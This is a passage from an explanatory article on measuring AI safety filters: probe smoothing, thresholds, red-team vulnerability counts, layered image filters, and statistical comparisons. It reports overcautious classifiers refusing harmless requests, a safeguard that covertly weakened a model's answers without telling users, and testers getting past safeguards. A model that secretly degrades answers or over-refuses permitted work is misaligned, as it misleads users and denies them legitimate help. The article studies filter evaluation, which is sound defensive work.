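
Repeated checks on a streamed reply add false flags, as with Na's sentence-by-sentence guard. If each of 20 checks had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, about 2% of safe replies would trigger at least one. Successive checks cover mostly the same text, so the real figure is lower, but the increase still matters. The probe produces a new score at every token, so a 500-token reply gets 500 scores.

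Smoothing reduces these false flags by averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's logits over a window of 16 tokens. If 15 of them have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 12, the average is −3, a score of about 5%. Without smoothing, the single token's score would be almost exactly 1 and would stop the reply. Smoothing also delays detection. If a reply turns harmful and the logits jump from −4 to 4, the average takes eight tokens to reach zero. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

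Training the probe raises a related problem because each label covers a whole exchange, so a harmful exchange and a harmless one may share the same innocent opening but have opposite labels. Ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error in proportion to e^z, where z is the smoothed logit. A token with a smoothed logit of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a logit of −4, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with little penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a single confident false alarm, which is appropriate because one flag ends the reply.

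Each version of the probe was tested on about 7,000 attack exchanges, with its threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The version with neither smoothing nor weighting let through the most attacks. Adding either technique helped, and using both worked best, with an attack success rate of about 1.4%.

The false-positive budget for a streaming filter should be set per reply. To set the threshold, the operator can record the highest smoothed score in each safe reference reply and apply the quantile method to those maxima.

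### Four Anthropic systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The oldest has one classifier for prompts and another for replies, and either can block. The next replaces both with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. The other two are the cascade of two classifiers and the final system with the probe. Cunningham and colleagues measured robustness by paying testers to try to get past each system. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

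| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 test queries | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then averaged scores | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

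The reduction in computation is large and clear. The evidence on robustness is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade, testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the oldest system, they would still do so about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed over the course of testing. Expert testers outside the paid programme did find attacks on the cascade that worked across all the questions, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

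Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in the first Constitutional Classifiers paper. The oldest system in their own table is a closer comparison. It refused 0.073% of traffic, so the final system's rate is about a third lower. However, the final system refuses more traffic than the cascade it improves on.

The live rates are also well below the reference rate. The researchers set the paired prompt and reply classifiers and the exchange classifier for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, but the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic, respectively. The cascade, whose more compute-intensive classifier had the same 0.1% setting, refused 0.036%. WildChat may contain more conversations that resemble violations than Anthropic's traffic does. Tehabsim and colleagues found the opposite error when thresholds they had set on curated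 instructions flagged far too many real prompts. An operator can check whether a filter flags more or less live traffic than intended by running it in logging mode before it blocks anything. Anthropic did this with the final system for a month from 1 December 2025.

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% on live traffic does not show how many refusals are mistakes. On 10 million exchanges a day, it means 5,000 refusals out of 550,000 escalations. If 1,000 of the exchanges were harmful, at least 4,000 of the refusals would be wrong. Some users would also be wrongly refused more often than others. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, although the probe and the classifiers all flagged the same share of WildChat.

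### Searching over many settings at once

An operator with two thresholds can try every sensible pair, but more settings multiply the combinations and make an automated search attractive. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tried this on a small scale with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an openly available chat model. Four safety instructions in the model's system prompt could each be on or off, and an output filter had three modes, which gives 2⁴ × 3 = 48 combinations. He tested each combination on 50 requests for malicious code, 50 prompts written to defeat safety rules and 50 harmless prompts.

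He then used Optuna, a free optimisation program, to search the same combinations. It tried 24 of them on 10 prompts from each set, and he retested the best five on all 50. The search found settings about as good as the best in the full grid in roughly an eighth of the time. It used 720 test prompts, or 1,470 with the retests, compared with 7,200 for the grid. Most of the saving came from using a fifth as many prompts per combination. With only 10 prompts in a set, a single answer changes the measured rate by 10 percentage points, so a search like this can easily rank a lucky combination above a better one.

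The results are hard to interpret. Abdulkadir's "strict" mode blocks replies that score at least 0.8 and his "mild" mode blocks those that score at least 0.5, so "strict" is the more lenient. With no safety instructions, the measured rate of harmful replies to malicious-code requests was 48% without a filter, 44% in mild mode and 38% in strict mode. A higher threshold cannot block more of the same replies, but the model wrote new replies for each test, and random differences between them could account for the gap of three harmful replies in 50 between the two modes.

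The same classifier both filtered the replies and judged the results. In mild mode, the system replaced every reply that scored 0.5 or more with a standard refusal, yet the classifier still rated 44% of the resulting replies as harmful. It scores the prompt and reply together, so it probably rated some refusals as harmful because of the prompts they answered. Abdulkadir acknowledges the bias of using one classifier for both jobs.

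A search also optimises only what its objective measures. Abdulkadir weighted the two attack success rates at 0.4 each, and delay and the rate of flagged replies to harmless prompts at 0.1 each. This objective doesn't penalise refusing a harmless request unless the classifier flags the refusal. An operator who uses a search should include over-blocking in the objective, weight it by the cost rule, and judge the winning combination with a different classifier or human reviewers on prompts the search did not use.

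### Training the generator to avoid the threshold

Operators can also change the scores of the outputs that reach the filter by retraining the generator. They commonly train it to produce fewer outputs that the filter blocks. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) argues that this encourages outputs just below the threshold, where the filter is least reliable.

The cost rule shows why that region is bad. Suppose a wrongful block costs 1 and a miss costs 9, so the best threshold is a 10% probability of being unsafe. Passing an output with a 1% probability costs 0.09 on average, and blocking one with a 90% probability costs 0.1. At exactly 10%, passing and blocking both cost 0.9. Ball and Haupt prove more generally that the system does worst when outputs score exactly at the threshold, provided that the threshold is optimal and that, as the score rises, the value of blocking never falls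 and the value of passing never increases.

Their method, Boundary Guidance, therefore rewards the generator for distance from the threshold in either direction:

reward = usefulness + |score − 0.5|

The distance term gives the same reward to a clearly safe answer, which the filter will pass, and a clearly unsafe one, which it will block. A separate model rates usefulness. Ball and Haupt trained four generators with Llama Guard 2 as the filter and had GPT-4.1 judge what users would see.

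| Generator | Harm score before | Harm score after | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

The changes in helpfulness for the 7B and 14B Qwen models were not statistically significant. Scores moved away from the threshold, as intended. On prompts written to defeat safety rules, the share of the smallest model's replies scoring below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 80% to 97%.

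The harm scores came from a different model than Llama Guard 2, the filter used in training, so the generators did not merely learn to produce text that Llama Guard 2 scores favorably. But the comparison is with the original generators, so it doesn't show that Boundary Guidance beats ordinary training against the filter. The proof also assumes an optimal threshold, while the experiments used 0.5. If the best threshold for a product is 0.1, the reward moves an output scored 0.4 down through the scores around 0.1, which are the worst region. Rewarding clearly unsafe outputs is also risky, because they are harmless only while the filter is running.

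### How the response changes the cost of an error

A flag need not lead to a refusal. The system can rewrite the answer, send it to a human reviewer or have a less capable model reply. Each response changes both costs in the cost rule. Suppose refusing a legitimate user costs 1 and giving a harmful answer costs 99, so with refusal as the only response, the threshold is 1%. Now add the option of answering with a weaker model, which costs a legitimate user 0.1 and gives a malicious one a tenth as much help, for a cost of 9.9. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, the expected costs are

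- 99p for answering normally
- 0.1(1 − p) + 9.9p for using the weaker model
- 1 − p for refusing

Answering normally has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 0.11%, and refusing has the lowest when p is above about 8.3%. In between, the weaker model should reply. The system should therefore start intervening at about a ninth of the original threshold but refuse much less often.

This depends on the gap between the two models. If the weaker model gave malicious users 95% as much help as the stronger one, using it would never be the best option, and the system should go back to answering below 1% and refusing above it.

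*RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) decides whether to intervene after seeing the generator's reply. It scores the prompt, using fixed rules for clear cases and a linear probe for the rest, and compares the score with two thresholds. If the generator answered a prompt that scores above the refusal threshold, RISA replaces the answer with a standard refusal. If the generator refused a prompt that scores below the allow threshold, RISA runs the generator again with safety guidance. It leaves the reply alone in all other cases, and also when the prompt's internal representation is too unlike the calibration data for the probe's score to be trustworthy.

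Replacing a harmful answer with a standard refusal always works, but correcting an unnecessary refusal is less dependable because the same generator must write a useful answer on its second attempt. RISA can still correct some of the unnecessary refusals that come from the generator's training.

### Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its main response to a flagged request was to have Claude Opus 4.8, then its next most capable model, answer instead and to notify the user. Anthropic's launch announcement said that Fable 5's skills in cyber security and biology were too dangerous to release without strong filters. The classifiers flag requests about cyber security, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned them conservatively and that they would catch harmless requests.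 For biology and chemistry, it chose to divert most requests to Opus 4.8.

A false flag could have a worse effect outside Anthropic's own apps. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, programs using the model through its API had to request the fallback, or a flag would return a refusal with a label for the classifier responsible. The same classifier at the same threshold could therefore leave one user with a slightly weaker answer and another with no answer.

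Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is the share of sessions flagged, whether correctly or not, so it is not a false-positive rate. It is also not comparable with the 0.05% in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which is measured per query and covers a narrower range of harms. If each session had 20 requests and flags were independent, a 5% session rate would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

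The average also hides large differences between uses. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. A biologist would have had a similar experience. Anthropic's system card reports very low over-refusal, but this covers only the model's own replies to harmless prompts, not the classifiers' false flags.

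Complaints began at once. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The strongest criticism concerned a safeguard that deliberately weakened Fable 5's answers, without telling users, when a classifier detected work on building advanced language models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

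Anthropic apologised within a day and switched to visible fallbacks. It explained, in a passage Willison also quotes, that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it to find its limits, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Visibility therefore affects the threshold, because a filter needs a wider margin if users can find its boundary.

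But each hidden false flag does much more harm than a visible one, so even a low rate is a concern. A user who receives a secretly weakened answer may rely on it, whereas one who receives a visible fallback can rephrase the request, complain or use another product. Under the cost rule, the greater harm calls for a higher threshold. Users also can't report mistakes they don't know about, so the developer loses a source of labels for correcting the classifier.

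On 12 June, Anthropic suspended the model after the US government imposed export controls in response to a report that Amazon researchers had got past its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company said this classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure.

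Anthropic's own tests weaken the case for that trade, because Opus 4.8 and several other less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in the report. Sending those requests to Opus 4.8 therefore prevented little or no harm, while the extra false flags affected ordinary programmers. Anthropic responds that the classifiers include a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only the margin, not the dangerous requests beyond it. This is a reasonable argument for having a margin, but it doesn't show how wide it should be, and Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

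Later updates reduced false flags without simply raising a threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing, after the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe in detail more harmless uses that are allowed, then retrained it on new data. If recall did not change, false flags fell by at least that much. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, which is weaker evidence than a recall figure. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic is relying on access programmes for verified professionals to serve legitimate researchers in those fields.

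For the next version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cyber security. Part of this reduction comes from a policy change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. The 60% therefore does not measure how much the classifier itself improved.

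## Measuring a filter against the same system without it

A developer can measure what a filter contributes by running the same system on the same inputs without it. In this unguarded baseline, the generator, its refusal training and its system prompt stay the same, and the filter is off or only logs its decisions. If 3% of outputs violate the policy in the baseline and 1% still reach the user with the filter on, the filter has removed two-thirds of the violations. Two products that share a generator but have different safeguards, such as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, can also be compared this way if both receive the same requests.

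### Four baselines that answer other questions

Some comparisons start from a helpful-only model, one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Suppose such a model gives harmful answers to 80% of test prompts, refusal training lowers this to 20%, and a filter lowers it to 5%. Together, the safeguards lower the rate by 75 percentage points, but the filter accounts for only 15 of them. The helpful-only model is the right baseline for judging all the safeguards together.

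A comparison with the previous release mixes the effects of changes in the generator, the filter and the policy. A new release can let through less harm with a worse filter if its generator produces fewer violations.

A keyword filter, which blocks any text containing a listed word, is a useful baseline for deciding whether a classifier is worth its extra cost. If the keyword filter catches 60 of 100 unsafe outputs and the classifier catches 85, the classifier's advantage is 25 outputs over the keyword filter and 85 over no filter.

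The weakest competing filter is one that blocks at random. Blocking 30% of outputs at random removes, on average, 30% of the harmful outputs and 30% of the legitimate ones. A real filter has to beat random blocking at the same flag rate, so its recall must exceed its flag rate. Recall divided by flag rate also equals precision divided by the base rate. At a threshold of 0.5, the invented filter in the first table had a recall of 80% and a flag rate of 12.5%, so it caught 6.4 times as many harmful outputs as random blocking would have.

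On a test set that contains only unsafe items, the flag rate equals recall. A filter with 90% recall on such a set might block few safe items, or it might block 90% of them too.

### Generating once and letting the filter log

The most reliable comparison uses a paired design, in which both conditions share the same outputs. The developer

1. collects test prompts, including safe ones,
2. generates an output for every prompt, with the filter unable to stop anything,
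3. runs the filter on each prompt and output and records its scores,
4. has a separate judge label the outputs without seeing those scores, and
5. counts the unsafe outputs twice, once including those that the filter flagged and once leaving them out.

The first count is the baseline and the second is the residual. If the developer generated new outputs for each condition instead, random differences between the outputs would mix with the filter's effect, as probably happened in Abdulkadir's comparison of filter modes. The developer can also use the stored scores to try other thresholds without generating new outputs.

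A log of the filter's decisions doesn't show whether the product acted on them or what users do after a block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's first paper on these filters, describes a fault that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Logging alone would have missed this, so the developer also needs a test with blocking switched on.

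The standard significance test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores items on which both conditions give the same result. Let b be the number of items that are unsafe only under condition A, and c the number that are unsafe only under condition B. If the conditions are equally safe, each of these items is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

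(b − c)² / (b + c)

and it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time when there is no real difference. With few such items, an exact calculation from coin-toss probabilities is better.

For a filter that only blocks, c is always zero, because blocking an output can't make it unsafe. Six blocked unsafe outputs are then enough for a significant result, because six coin tosses all land the same way with probability 2 × 0.5⁶, or 3.1%. A filter that blocks at random would also reach significance once it had blocked six unsafe outputs. McNemar's test is more informative for comparing two filters, or for evaluating a guard that rewrites text and could make some outputs worse.

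Pairing can make the evidence much stronger. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) sent the same harmful prompts to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers by 1.72 percentage points, and an exact McNemar test gave a p-value of 0.0535, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. With two independent samples of about 1,600 prompts each, the same difference would have given a p-value of about 0.21.

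### ChatGPT Images 2.0, layer by layer

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports one of the most useful published evaluations of this kind. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce images that violate its policy and generated 3,112 images from them in the standard mode. An automated grader labelled each image by the consensus of ten judgements, and it labelled 685 (22.0%) as violations. The filter has a prompt layer, which checks the request, and an image layer, which checks the finished image. OpenAI then checked which of the 685 violations each layer would have stopped.

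The image layer caught 598 of the violations and the prompt layer caught 529. At least one of them caught 658, which leaves 27. The number that both caught follows by subtraction, because adding 598 and 529 counts those images twice:

598 + 529 − 658 = 469

The other entries in the table follow in the same way.

| | Prompt layer caught | Prompt layer missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image layer caught | 469 | 129 | 598 |
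| Image layer missed | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

Each layer's standalone contribution is everything it catches by itself, 598 for the image layer and 529 for the prompt layer, which adds up to far more than the 658 that the two layers catch together. Its incremental contribution is what it catches and the other layer misses, 129 for the image layer and 60 for the prompt layer. The incremental contributions total only 189 because they exclude the 469 that both layers caught.

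An operator deciding whether to remove a layer needs the incremental figure. The 60 violations that only the prompt layer catches are just 8.8% of the total, but without that layer the number getting through would more than triple, from 27 to 87. Removing the image layer would raise it to 156. The prompt layer also saves computation, because it can stop a request before the system generates a picture.

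To divide all 658 catches between the layers, an analyst can use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. The method averages each layer's added catches over every order in which a developer could install the layers:

- Image layer: (598 + 129) / 2 = 363.5
- Prompt layer: (529 + 60) / 2 = 294.5

The shares sum to 658. With two layers, the method splits the 469 shared catches equally between them. This is a fair way to report credit, but it doesn't predict what would happen if an operator removed a layer.

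McNemar's test can compare the layers. Only the image layer caught 129 of the violations, and only the prompt layer caught 60, so the statistic is 69² / 189, or 25.2, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84. The image layer catches more of these violations at its current threshold. It may also block more safe images, and if it does, a different threshold could reverse the comparison.

The layers also tend to miss the same images. The image layer missed 12.7% of violations and the prompt layer 22.8%. If the misses were independent, both layers would miss

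685 × 0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 20

images, compared with the 27 that OpenAI observed. The image layer missed 17% of the violations that the prompt layer missed, but only 11% of those it caught. The correlation is modest, and the evidence for it is borderline, with a p-value of about 0.05. Still, multiplying the two miss rates would have understated the number getting through by about a quarter.

### Lower recall with the same residual

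Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which reasons about a request and uses tools before making the image. Its first run on the 3,112 prompts produced so few violations that OpenAI repeated the prompts until it had 6,944 images.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violations before filtering | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
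| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violations left, as a share of all images | 27 (0.87%) | 58 (0.84%) |

A reader who looked only at recall would conclude that thinking mode is less safe, since its filter misses 12.5% of violations instead of 3.9%. But the residual rate is the base rate multiplied by the miss rate:

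- Standard mode: 22.0% × 3.9% = 0.87%
- Thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% = 0.84%

The two modes let through about the same share. With only 27 misses, the true rate for the standard mode could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.3%, so the small difference between the modes could be due to chance. The thinking-mode rate is also less certain than it would be with 6,944 independent images, since many of the images come from the same prompts.

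OpenAI says it trained the thinking model to turn violating requests into safe pictures, which may also explain the lower recall. If the generator now handles the obvious cases itself, the remaining violations are likely to be harder to recognise. The prompt layer's recall fell most, from 77.2% to 47.8%, which would make sense if more of the remaining violations came from requests that looked acceptable. In this mode the two layers shared 58 misses, close to the 56 expected if their misses were independent.

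The baselines show that the generator improved by a factor of about three in thinking mode, while the filter's miss rate rose by about the same factor. Comparing the two modes only with filters on would reveal neither change. If OpenAI could restore the 96.1% recall on thinking-mode images, the residual rate would fall to about 0.26%.

OpenAI measured all these rates on prompts it designed to cause violations, and it warns that such prompts are far rarer in ordinary traffic. Recall may also differ in ordinary traffic, because accidental violations may look different from deliberate ones.

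### Constitutional Classifiers with and without the classifiers

For text, Sharma and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without a pair of classifiers trained to block help with chemical weapons. The version without the classifiers still had its refusal training. On synthetic attacks built around ten questions, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. They increased computation by 23.7%.

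The classifiers also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, or about 19 conversations. With so few, the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points. This increase includes only the refusals that the classifiers add, because a flag makes no difference to the user if the model would have refused the request anyway. For one of their test sets, Sharma and colleagues set the classifiers' thresholds to allow a false positive rate at most half a percentage point above the unguarded system's.

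The trained classifiers also did better than general models instructed to classify, which are a harder baseline to beat than a keyword filter. Sharma and colleagues tried three versions of these instructed models, and the trained classifiers blocked more attacks, added fewer refusals and used less computation than all of them.

A second experiment used an earlier prototype and a random tenth of the prompts that paid human testers had sent while trying to get past it. An answer counted as harmful if it was at least half as detailed as a helpful-only model's.

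| System | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, prompt classifier and reply classifier | 0.5% |

The classifiers removed about 96% of the harm that remained after refusal training, similar to the reduction of at least 94% in the synthetic test. But the baseline was only 14% with human testers, compared with 86% in the synthetic test. Sharma and colleagues had discarded synthetic prompts that failed even against a helpful-only model, which raises the baseline. The human testers had often changed their questions so much to avoid the classifiers that even a helpful-only model gave few harmful answers.

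Replaying those prompts without the classifiers therefore understates what the classifiers do. People facing an unguarded model would have had no reason to disguise their questions and would have got useful answers more often. A paired test measures the filter's effect on a fixed set of prompts, but a working filter also changes what people send, and that effect is harder to measure.

The prototype cut harmful answers from 14% to 0.5%, but it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Random blocking at that rate would have cut harmful answers to about 8%, so the prototype was far better than chance but unusable as a product. An improved version with the same policy did better on the same prompts and wrongly refused only about 1.74% of traffic, although the testers had not been trying to get past that version.

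### Four guards added in one order

When a system has more than two filters, developers often add them one at a time and report the improvement at each step. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) does this with DeepResearchGuard, which protects agents that plan research, search the web and write a report. It has one guard each for the user's request, the plan, the web sources and the finished report. A guard can stop the work or rewrite the material and let it continue.

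The benchmark has 828 requests, 628 risky and 200 safe. OpenAI's o4-mini served as both the research model and the guard.

| Guards in use | Defence success | Increase (percentage points) | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.41% | | 13.73% |
| Request | 45.06% | 12.65 | 6.39% |
| Request and plan | 48.43% | 3.37 | 6.51% |
| Request, plan and sources | 50.12% | 1.69 | 6.75% |
| All four | 53.73% | 3.61 | 6.51% |

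Huang and colleagues conclude that the request guard contributes most, but they added it first, so its measured contribution includes risky requests that a later guard would otherwise have stopped. Its 12.65 points measure its effect alone, while the report guard's 3.61 points measure what it added to the other three guards. In the Images 2.0 evaluation, the same image layer would account for 598 catches if added first and 129 if added second.

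The request guard may well be the most valuable of the four, but this experiment can't establish that. Adding it after the other three would show how much protection the system loses without it. Calculating Shapley values would require testing all 16 combinations of the four guards, and Huang and colleagues tested five. A research agent's results also vary between runs, so an increase as small as 1.69 points could be due to chance.

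The baseline of 32.41% is probably too low. Huang and colleagues count a guard as successful if it blocks or revises a risky request, but the system without guards succeeds only by refusing. A third of the risky requests (208 of 628) are badly formatted, full of typing errors or excessively large, rather than harmful in the usual sense. A model without guards that made sensible use of a garbled request would count as failing, even though a guard that tidied the same request first would count as successful.

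The reported rates may also use the wrong denominators. Huang and colleagues define defence success as a share of risky requests and over-refusal as a share of safe ones. Yet every rate in the table matches a whole number of requests out of 830, and the over-refusal rates don't match whole numbers out of 200. If the rates were calculated over all 830 requests in the benchmark, the complete system wrongly refused about 54 of the 200 safe requests, or 27% instead of the reported 6.51%. Its defence success on risky requests would be about 71%, and the baseline's about 43%.

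Adding the request guard reduced over-refusal because the guard rewrites some requests, and the research model then refuses fewer of them. A filter that only blocks could not do this. Logging can't measure the effect because the guard changes what the generator receives. The developer has to run the system with and without the guard, ideally several times per request, and count the outputs that got worse as well as those that improved.

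### Tests without safe prompts

The Images 2.0 card gives no over-blocking rate. Its headline measure, "safe output", is the share of images that either comply with the policy or would be stopped by a filter. The standard mode scored 99.1%, but a system that blocked every image would score 100%. Without any filter the score would have been 78.0%, because 2,427 of the 3,112 images complied with the policy. OpenAI doesn't report how many of those 2,427 the filters would also have stopped. That number would cover only prompts written to cause trouble, so measuring over-blocking properly would also require ordinary requests.

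OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator built into GPT-4o, had reported over-blocking figures a year earlier. It compares the prompt and output filters alone with the same filters plus refusals by the chat model. The table gives failure rates, calculated as 1 minus the scores OpenAI published.

| Test prompts | Unsafe output: filters only | Unsafe output: with refusals | Over-refusal: filters only | Over-refusal: with refusals |
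|---|---|---|---|---|
| From external testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the external testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals lowered the unsafe rate by 1.6 percentage points and raised over-refusal by 8.5. On the automatically generated prompts, they lowered the unsafe rate by 0.6 points and raised over-refusal by 6.9. The tradeoff looks poor on both sets, although the cost rule could still justify it. On prompts based on real-world use, both changes were only 0.3 points.

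The comparison measures how much refusals add when the filters are already running. It can't show how much the filters add, because the 4o card has no row with them switched off. The filters' contribution could also be small if the chat model would have refused most of the requests they blocked. To apply the cost rule, an operator needs both an unguarded baseline and a measure of over-blocking. Of these, the 4o card reports only over-blocking, and the Images 2.0 card reports only the baseline.

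### When the judge shares the filter's blind spots

Every figure for recall or residual harm depends on how outputs are labelled as unsafe. If the filter's own model labels them, with the same instructions and threshold, the filter will appear to have missed nothing.

A judge that merely resembles the filter causes a smaller version of the same error. Suppose 100 outputs are unsafe and the filter catches 80. The judge labels those 80 as unsafe, but only 10 of the 20 that the filter missed. Measured recall is then 80 out of 90, or 89%, instead of 80%, and the measured residual is 10 unsafe outputs instead of 20.

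OpenAI ran its Images 2.0 grader with high reasoning effort and took the consensus of ten judgements. Repetition reduces random mistakes but doesn't correct those the grader makes every time. The card doesn't specify whether the grader uses the same underlying model as the image filter. The result is sensitive to consistent grader mistakes because only 27 misses were recorded, while the grader passed 2,427 images. If 1% of those images were violations that the filters had also missed, there would be about 24 more misses, and the residual rate would rise from 0.87% to 1.6%. People could check for such violations by labelling a random sample of the images that both the grader and the filters passed.

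Using the same judge for training and evaluation creates a related problem. Latif and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to score a small model's answers during training and to measure its safety afterwards, with nearly the same criteria. The model may have become safer, or it may partly have learned to write answers that this judge accepts. They acknowledge that their additional judges don't independently confirm the improvement.

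Their audit of commercial models also shows that a baseline can include filters the evaluator never intended to test. In one benchmark, GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 115 of 1,200 prompts, and the provider blocked another 96. Latif and colleagues counted all 211 as safe, which gave an unsafe rate of 2.5%. Among the 989 answers the judge evaluated, the rate was 3.0%. The 2.5% rate describes the product as customers encounter it. To measure an unguarded baseline, an evaluator would need the missing answers, which outsiders generally can't obtain.

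### A guardrail removed after training

A result described as "without the guardrail" may not come from a test of the guardrail. In their main experiment, Latif and colleagues used a safety system prompt as the guardrail, rather than a classifier. They used the prompt to instruct VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to assess each request, refuse to give harmful help and answer harmless questions. They included it during training to produce more safe answers for the model to learn from, then removed it for the final test because they expected people who download an open model to run it without such a prompt.

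On 200 harmful prompts with eight answers each, 15.4% of the original model's responses were unsafe, compared with 9.9% of the retrained model's. Neither model had the system prompt during the test, so the 5.5-point difference measures the effect of the whole training procedure on the model's weights, not the guardrail's effect while it is running. To measure the guardrail's effect, Latif and colleagues would have had to test the same weights on the same prompts with and without the system prompt. Their validation runs did include the system prompt, but they used different test prompts and sampling settings.

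The 5.5-point difference also doesn't show how much the guardrail helped during training. Measuring that requires a second training run identical except for the system prompt. Latif and colleagues did an exploratory run without the prompt, in which the unsafe rate was 18.3% after 10 steps and 16.3% after 50, but the model in the main result had trained for 150 steps. A complete experiment would train one model with the system prompt and one without, then test each model with and without it.

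## What still gets through

The residual rate, the share of all items that are unsafe and still reach the user, depends on the generator as well as the filter:

residual rate = the generator's unsafe rate × (1 − recall)

If 2% of a generator's outputs are unsafe and the filter catches 90% of those, the residual rate is 0.2%. Either halving the generator's unsafe rate or raising the filter's recall to 95% would lower the residual rate to 0.1%.

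The second factor, 1 − recall, is the miss rate. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges a day, 1,000 of them harmful, threshold B has a recall of 80%. Its miss rate is therefore 20%, meaning that one in five harmful exchanges gets through. Its residual rate is only 0.002%, because just one in 50,000 of all exchanges is harmful and gets through.

Multiplying the residual rate by the volume gives the expected number of harmful outputs, here 200 a day. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026), OpenAI's users create about 4 billion images a week. At that volume, even a residual rate of one in a million would mean 4,000 unsafe images a week.

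### Residual risk in official documents

None of these figures is weighted by severity. Suppose a filter passes 100 unsafe answers a day, of which 99 do one unit of harm each and one does 10,000. An update that catches the serious answer but passes an additional 200 mild ones would roughly triple the residual rate while cutting the total harm from 10,099 units to 299.

Residual risk depends partly on severity. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. It defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment", a wording taken from an international standard. NIST wants providers to document this risk so that users know about it, but leaves each organisation to decide how much is tolerable. NIST is revising the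 framework.

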